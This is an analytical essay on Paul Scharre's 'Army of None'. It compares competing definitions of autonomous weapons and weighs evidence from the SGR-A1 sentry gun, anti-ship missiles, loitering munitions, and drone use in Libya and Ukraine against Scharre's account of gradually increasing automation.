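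The record of trials and deployment is patchy. StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2008) reported that South Korea had halted a plan to replace some border guards with sensors and armed robots because the sensors had failed to detect people crossing during a year-long test. Agence France-Presse's *S. Korea Deploys Sentry Robot Along N. Korea Border* (2010) reported that one unit, costing 400 million won (about $330,000), had gone to a guard post the month before. Despite the word "deploys" in the headline, the defense ministry spokesman said only that the military was testing such robots.

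A different South Korean gun turret, the Super aEgis 2, adds to the confusion. StrategyPage (2011) reported that South Korea was installing it along the DMZ, with human operators controlling its fire. Crootof was not sure whether it had been deployed and thought that, like the SGR-A1, it could be set to fire with no human involved.

Samsung said its sentries were deployed along the DMZ and in the Panama Canal Zone, according to SecurityInformed. Velez-Green wrote that several units were reportedly operational by 2015. It is unclear whether any are still in service in 2026.

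Whether the SGR-A1 chooses its own targets matters to Scharre's survey because the sentry gun is designed to target people. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz wrote that supervised autonomous weapons "only target objects," and mentioned the conflicting reports about the gun in a footnote. If the automatic mode exists, their claim is wrong. In the book, Scharre says more cautiously that such weapons "generally" target objects.

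An automatic mode would also endanger civilians. Scharre warns that a gun of this kind could kill people fleeing North Korea. Velez-Green says that Samsung's engineers programmed the robot to treat any human in the DMZ as an enemy, and defends this by saying that there are no civilians there. But StrategyPage's account of the failed test mentions refugees among the people the sensors had missed.

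Scharre concludes that it is "essentially impossible" to know the robot's real design without inspecting it. The later evidence makes human control seem somewhat more likely than his account does, but it does not overturn his conclusion.

### Do homing missiles already select targets?

Mark Gubrud, a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, thinks Scharre's distinction cannot be maintained. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Gubrud (2015) first points out that the Pentagon's directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack only targets that a human has "selected," but does not say how the human must specify them, which could be by name, type, location or behavior. He expects looser specifications to count as the technology improves.

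An anti-ship missile nearing an unknown ship has only sensor data to go on, and weather and enemy countermeasures can degrade that data. Its computer scores how well the data match a stored description and attacks if the score is high enough. Designers cannot require certainty, because the missile would then never hit anything. Gubrud says the machine is making a decision, which it can get wrong. The distant operator may have had a particular ship in mind, but the missile can act only on the match.

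Gubrud therefore proposes "autonomy without mystery", under which a weapon is autonomous whenever it operates without further human intervention. If the weapon hits what its user wanted, he writes, "It just means it hasn't malfunctioned (yet)." Under this definition, many homing missiles already in service are autonomous, including all those that find their target only after launch.

Scharre and Horowitz had already replied to an earlier version of this argument. If having a seeker means selecting a target, they wrote, then autonomous weapons have existed since the Wren torpedo of the 1940s and the whole debate is "a lot of fuss for nothing." After a U-boat crew fired the Wren at a ship, they explained, it ran straight for 400 meters before its listening device switched on and corrected its aim. In their view, it worked much like an unguided projectile that could make up for a bad shot.

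In a 2014 article that CNAS (2014) excerpted, they also warned that some activists were pushing to ban both the robots of science fiction and precision weapons that had greatly reduced civilian casualties.

Gubrud answers that "the fuss is not about the past, it is about the future." He accepts that old weapons fall under his definition and does not want to ban them all. A treaty could list exceptions, such as defenses against incoming missiles, if humans supervised them. The remark about the Wren is weaker than it appears, because a definition can cover old weapons without condemning them. The account of how crews used it is a better argument, since a torpedo fired at a ship the crew has just found has very little left to choose.

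That account is less convincing for newer missiles. Gubrud's main example is the American Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which its manufacturer's video showed searching for an enemy fleet and choosing one ship among several, with no human in contact. The Pentagon classed the missile as semi-autonomous, but Gubrud would ban it, so the choice of definition could determine whether it is allowed.

Crootof's objection is narrower, and the example of the Wren has little bearing on it. She defines an autonomous weapon as one that is "capable of independently selecting and engaging targets" based on information it has gathered and constraints programmed into it. Under this definition, a missile that uses its seeker to hit a specific target chosen in advance is semi-autonomous, while one that looks for anything with certain characteristics is autonomous. She compares this to a robot vacuum cleaner,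 which can clean one spot its owner has picked or go over a whole room and find the dirt itself. She also criticizes Gubrud's definition for lumping together weapons with very different levels of human involvement.

She disagrees with Scharre mainly about whether a weapon's capability or its use makes it autonomous. She considers a weapon that can select targets autonomous even if its owners never use that mode, just as the vacuum cleaner is still a robot when it cleans only one spot. She therefore classes the SGR-A1 as autonomous, though she accepts that South Korea runs it with human approval. Her classification relies on the same disputed reports of an automatic mode, so if Samsung's denial is true, the gun is semi-autonomous by her definition too.

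### Checking a weapon's class from outside

An inspector could tell from a Harpy's fuel and speed that it can search for hours, and from its lack of a radio link that nobody can approve its target in flight. But the 2015 definition depends on what the users intend. If a crew sent a Harpy to destroy one radar that they had already located, that flight would look semi-autonomous, even though the Harpy might still dive into a different radar.

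Scharre accepted in 2014 that if an aircrew released a Sensor Fuzed Weapon without knowing of any vehicles below, the weapon "would be selecting its own targets." The same weapon can therefore count as selecting its own targets on one mission but not on another, depending on what the crew knows.

Software makes the problem worse, because a Brimstone with the radar-only mode enabled need not look any different from one without it. The dispute over the SGR-A1 is about whether a program waits for a command before it fires. Scharre suggests that direct inspection could settle the question, but it would reveal only the software installed that day. Gubrud points out that engineers could easily modify a weapon that needs only a human "Go" so that it no longer needs one.

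A limit on how long a weapon can search would be easier to check, at least for missiles, because a missile's search time depends on its fuel and engine. The limit would fit Scharre's emphasis on freedom to search, but it would not help with a sentry gun, which can stay in place indefinitely whether or not a human controls the trigger.

Crootof's definition leaves out intention, but in practice an inspector would still need access to all of a gun's software to prove that it could not fire by itself. She also counts a weapon as autonomous in effect unless the human who approves an attack has enough time to judge the target and the likely harm. She therefore lists Israel's Iron Dome rocket defense as autonomous, even though an operator has to approve each launch, because the operator has only seconds to do so. Scharre would count that operator as a human in the loop. Crootof says that the time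 required will vary with the situation, so her test cannot be applied to the machine alone either.

Gubrud suggests checking attacks instead of weapons. Each time an operator approved an attack, the system would store an encrypted record of the decision and the data behind it, so that others could later verify that a human had been in control. This would work only if governments agreed to hand over the records, and it would reveal a violation only after the attack. A human can also approve an attack without being in control of it. For example, a record from the Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 would have shown that a human approved the shot.

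## How autonomy spreads into weapons by small steps

Scharre expects autonomous weapons to develop from ordinary ones through many small additions. In chapter 3 of *Army of None* he calls this "creeping automation" and traces it back to the Gatling gun, the hand-cranked machine gun of the 1860s. He never lists the causes in one place, but the book describes five pressures toward autonomy and several reasons why militaries had mostly resisted them by 2018.

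### What pushes militaries toward autonomy

Precision missiles make automatic defenses necessary because an attacker can send accurate weapons faster than people can respond. The crew of a vehicle with an active protection system, such as Russia's Arena, could not approve each shot in time. Scharre expects this pressure to grow. He told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that thousands of cooperating drones and missiles arriving at once would force defenders to automate.

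Jamming cuts the link between a weapon and its operator. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, designed its CODE program so that one person could command a group of drones over a link of no more than 50 kilobits per second, about the speed of a 1990s dial-up modem. Scharre calculates in chapter 4 that this is enough to keep a human in the loop. A recognizable picture of a military vehicle takes 10 to 20 kilobytes, or 80 to 160 kilobits, so the link could carry one every two or three seconds. But if the link fails completely, the drone can only do what its programmers decided beforehand. It might fly home, hit fixed targets that a human had already approved, or attack whatever it finds.

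Some existing weapons are one modification away from autonomy. The Brimstone missile would need only an engine that let it circle over its kill box. The Uran-9, a Russian armed ground vehicle, would need new software. Videos show people controlling it remotely, but Scharre thinks engineers could program it to attack tanks by itself, since tanks are large and hard to confuse with civilian vehicles. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that American procurement rules are written as if a weapon will keep the abilities it had when the military bought it, but a software update could greatly expand those abilities a week later.

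A missile sent to look for a target is lost if it finds nothing. A reusable drone avoids this waste because it can return with its weapons unused and search again the next day.

Finally, states worry that their rivals will go first. In 2013 Russia's chief of staff, Valery Gerasimov, predicted a fully robotic unit that could fight independently. Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, cited the prediction in a speech two years later. Work also often asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. Scharre found that most governments were keeping humans in the loop while leaving themselves the option of removing them. Horowitz and Scharre had already warned in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) that militaries, which normally do not want weapons they cannot control, might accept less control to keep pace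 with others.

### Lockheed's changing description of LRASM

Small steps are hard to track from outside, partly because manufacturers change how they describe their products. Lockheed Martin's Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) can fly up to 500 nautical miles and steer around threats. According to chapter 4 of Scharre's book, Lockheed's website once used the word "autonomous" three times to describe it. After a critical New York Times article in November 2014, the company changed the word to "semiautonomous" in several places. Later it dropped that word too and wrote only of "precision routing and guidance" and "advanced guidance." Scharre presumes that the missile stayed the same.

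Scharre classifies LRASM from Lockheed's promotional video, which Gubrud also cites as evidence that the missile chooses among ships. In the video, a satellite locates a group of enemy ships and a sailor fires two missiles at a particular cruiser. The missiles then lose contact with the sailor. One of them detects five objects, rules out two that lie outside the area the cruiser could have reached, and picks the one that matches its stored description. Scharre calls this semi-autonomous because the missile is only confirming a ship that a human chose. If Lockheed's phrase "predefined target" meant any enemy ship, he would call the missile autonomous. His reading of the video is fair, but everything goes well on the mission it shows, so it doesn't show what the missile would do if two ships matched the description or if the original information was poor.

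Other companies have instead exaggerated how autonomous their weapons are. In 2017 the Russian arms maker Kalashnikov announced a "fully automated combat module" that would reportedly identify targets and make decisions, but Scharre could not check this claim.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published in October 2026, Horowitz and the analyst Lauren Kahn say that the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic broke with each other this year partly because they meant different things by an autonomous weapon. Horowitz and Kahn want people to ask how autonomous a weapon is, rather than whether it is autonomous. This is a noticeable change of emphasis for Horowitz, who helped define the three classes in 2015. Their question also fits Scharre's account of gradual automation better than the classes do, because a weapon can become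 much more autonomous without changing class.

### Why officers did not want to fire the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile

The technology for a simple fully autonomous weapon has existed since the 1980s, but Scharre found only one in service, Harpy. He asked Bryan McGrath, a retired naval officer who had trained on the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM), why this was so.

TASM could fly beyond the range of the launching ship's sensors, so a helicopter or patrol aircraft usually had to find the target. By the time the missile arrived, the target had moved. It could be anywhere in a circle whose radius was its speed multiplied by the time since the last sighting. A ship moving at 30 knots could be anywhere within 15 nautical miles after half an hour, an area of about 700 square nautical miles. After an hour, the area would be four times as large.

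TASM dealt with this uncertainty by flying a search pattern, but it could not reliably distinguish an enemy warship from a merchant ship. The wider it searched, the more likely it was to meet a merchant ship first. McGrath called it "a weapon we just didn't want to fire." Commanders might have accepted the risk of hitting a merchant ship in an all-out war with the Soviet Navy, but in any lesser conflict they were unlikely to get permission to fire.

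He also worried about wasting missiles, because they were expensive, he had few of them, and he might have to fight again the next day. Even with a missile that could search by itself, he would have wanted to know that a target was there.

Scharre asked McGrath what he would most like in a future missile, and McGrath chose a datalink over autonomy. With a link, the crew can send the missile the target's new position, so the missile has much less sea to search. The Navy's later Block IV Tomahawk, which attacks targets on land, has a two-way satellite link. A commander can use one missile's sensors to see whether an earlier missile destroyed the target and, if so, send the second missile elsewhere.

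McGrath is only one officer, and the Navy retired TASM in 1994, after the Soviet fleet it was meant to fight had ceased to exist. But his explanation fits other cases. The US military never fielded two experimental loitering munitions that Scharre and Horowitz mention, LOCAAS for attacking tanks and Tacit Rainbow for attacking radars.

### Resistance to combat drones

The American services also resisted drones that would take over pilots' combat jobs. The experimental X-45A, demonstrated in 2004, was the first drone designed for combat missions. The Pentagon canceled the program behind it in 2006, even though defense budgets were booming and it was sending thousands of surveillance drones to Iraq and Afghanistan. The Navy carried on with the X-47B, which landed on an aircraft carrier and refueled in flight without a pilot. It then chose to build a tanker, the MQ-25, even though Chinese missiles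 could outrange its carriers' aircraft and members of Congress wanted a combat drone.

Scharre uses this history to show that the Pentagon was not rushing toward robotic weapons. The history is weaker evidence about autonomy, because a service can oppose combat drones to protect pilots' jobs whether or not the drones choose their own targets. The resistance has also faded, and the United States is now developing uncrewed fighters under its Collaborative Combat Aircraft program, which, according to Small Wars Journal, aims to keep the decision to use force with a human. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones as a case study and identifies eight bottlenecks that still slow adoption.

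In chapter 7 of his book, Scharre called it "unnecessarily alarmist" to say an arms race in autonomous weapons had begun, though countries might be "at the starting blocks." Apart from Harpy, the weapons he had examined mostly kept humans in the loop. He acknowledged he could see much less of what authoritarian governments were doing.

### Has human control increased or decreased?

Scharre and Horowitz argue that seventy years of automation in guided weapons have given people more control over force. Air forces once carpet-bombed whole cities, but they can now aim at one building, or even one floor. Some human rights groups have suggested that dropping unguided bombs on a city could be a war crime when guided ones are available.

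The international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss draw a much less comforting lesson. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018), they argue that standards of acceptable conduct come from military practice as well as from treaties and public debate. Their 2022 book, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, applies this to air defenses. Militaries spent decades automating these systems with little public discussion, and a smaller role for the operator came to seem normal. By the time diplomats began to discuss how much human control to require, this practice had already lowered the standard.

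Both arguments can be right because they concern different kinds of control. A guided bomb gives its user better control over where the explosion happens. Bode and Huelss are concerned with how well the user understands and can question the decision to attack. A Patriot missile is very precise, but its precision did not help the crew who fired one at a British Tornado in 2003 to understand or question that decision.

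The 2015 paper on meaningful human control provides some unintended support for Bode and Huelss. Horowitz and Scharre write that a definition of human control is usable only if it fits the ways people already use weapons. They say the pilot who fires a long-range air-to-air missile has meaningful control, so existing practice helps to set their standard. But they do not approve everything militaries already do, because they also require operators to make informed decisions, have enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and have proper training with a tested weapon. The Patriot crews of 2003 would have failed at least the training requirement.

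In his 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre said that militaries have not widely used the automated modes of air defenses in combat. If so, owning and training with these systems must have done more to change the standard than fighting with them. The war in Ukraine may now be changing it faster. The Cipher Brief examines what happens there when a human is nominally in the loop but has more targets than any operator can review.

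### Kargu-2, Harpy and Harop in combat

The best-known claim that a fully autonomous weapon had been used in combat concerns Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the Libyan government had used drones and loitering munitions in 2020 against the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. One of the weapons was the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive. The panel called it a lethal autonomous weapon and said users had programmed such weapons to attack without a data connection to an operator.

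The panel established that the Kargu-2 was in Libya. It did not document any strike in which a Kargu-2 had picked its own target, or identify anyone killed that way. The manufacturer's chief executive later said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. Under Scharre's rule, a Kargu-2 that searched for soldiers with no link to an operator would be fully autonomous, while one that an operator pointed at a truck would be semi-autonomous. Nobody has shown publicly which happened.

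There is less doubt that armies have used Harop in combat. Azerbaijan used it against Armenian forces in 2016 and 2020. In May 2025 Pakistan's military said it had shot down Harops launched by India, and Indian news outlets reported that Harpy had also attacked Pakistani air defenses. A Harop attack is semi-autonomous if an operator chose the target, but the public record rarely shows whether one did. If the Indian reports about Harpy are correct, India used a fully autonomous weapon in the 2025 fighting, although it received far less attention than the drones in Libya because Harpy targets radars instead of people.

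### Drones in Ukraine

Ukraine is the best test of Scharre's account because jamming there is intense and both sides constantly modify their drones. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes add-on software that lets ordinary drones recognize a target and fly the last stretch to it. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* describes one drone, the Bumblebee, that will still hit the target its pilot chose after losing contact. Because the pilot has already picked the target, these drones are semi-autonomous under Scharre's rule and work much like homing munitions.

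A test in mid-2024 reportedly went further. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported an account from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker and senior figure in the Ukrainian defense industry. By his account, ten drones near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, cut their communications, searched an area with onboard AI and attacked what they found. They killed at least two Russian soldiers, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026).

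If the account is accurate, the drones were fully autonomous weapons hunting people, but this is uncertain. Kokhanovskyy is the only source, and Ukraine's government has not confirmed the claim. It is also unclear how long the drones searched and whether their crew already knew that a particular group of soldiers was there. Scharre classes Brimstone as semi-autonomous because its operators have that kind of knowledge. Kokhanovskyy's statement that "everything will be dead" in the selected area suggests that the crew chose a place and let the drones choose the targets.

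Tom's Hardware reports that Ukraine bans fully autonomous final targeting of humans, but that officials were discussing with defense companies how to loosen the rule. Ukraine has also tested drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to its former defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov.

The evidence is better for a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that operators programmed a small Molniya drone to fly to a particular gas station and find its exact target there by itself, probably propane tanks. It hit a wall on the way in and killed three civilians. Investigators found that the drones used in these attacks had no antennas and carried a small Nvidia computer. The computer was not encrypted, so investigators could read the stored terrain images and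 the code that showed what the drone would attack. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same reporting, adds that about six drones flew together, that none transmitted a radio signal, and that the wreckage shown to reporters came from other drones, not the one that killed the civilians.

News reports called the Molniya fully autonomous, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that its operators "selected a target category, not a victim," but they had also selected the gas station. Under Scharre's rule, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a specific group of targets that a human has chosen, and the tanks at one gas station look like such a group. The drone seems to have had little more freedom than a Brimstone fired into a small kill box. It was probably semi-autonomous by his rule, unless it could have gone on to look for tanks elsewhere. That would not make the attack any more lawful, but it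 shows that a weapon can qualify for a reassuring label even if nobody can call it back and it kills bystanders.

These cases support much of Scharre's account. Jamming encouraged both sides to move more control of the attack onto the drone itself, and cheap software and computers were enough to do it. He was less accurate about how commanders would come to accept the risk of wasting a weapon. He expected reusable drones to overcome their reluctance to fire without a known target, but the Molniya destroys itself and is cheap enough to lose, with an Nvidia computer that costs only a few hundred dollars.

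He also gave little weight to the safety of operators. Kramer reports that drone pilots have become prime targets in Ukraine, which is a reason to do without pilots even when the radio works. On the other hand, some drones now trail a fiber-optic cable, so radio jamming cannot cut them off from the pilot. Scharre had dismissed wires as useful only over short distances.

### What Scharre has said since 2018

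Scharre has been cautious about whether anyone has fielded a fully autonomous weapon. *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (Scharre, 2024) opens with the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone whose maker said in 2023 that it had fielded one. Scharre presents this as the company's claim, not as an established fact.

In the later interview with 80,000 Hours, he said the drones in Ukraine were mostly remotely controlled. He thought "isolated examples" of autonomous weapons on the battlefield were likely within five to ten years, and that militaries might integrate them more widely in 15 to 20. He expected strong competitive pressure to take humans out of the loop in at least some situations, and said what works in battle would decide the matter. If Kokhanovskyy's account of the 2024 test is true, an isolated example already existed when Scharre made that forecast.
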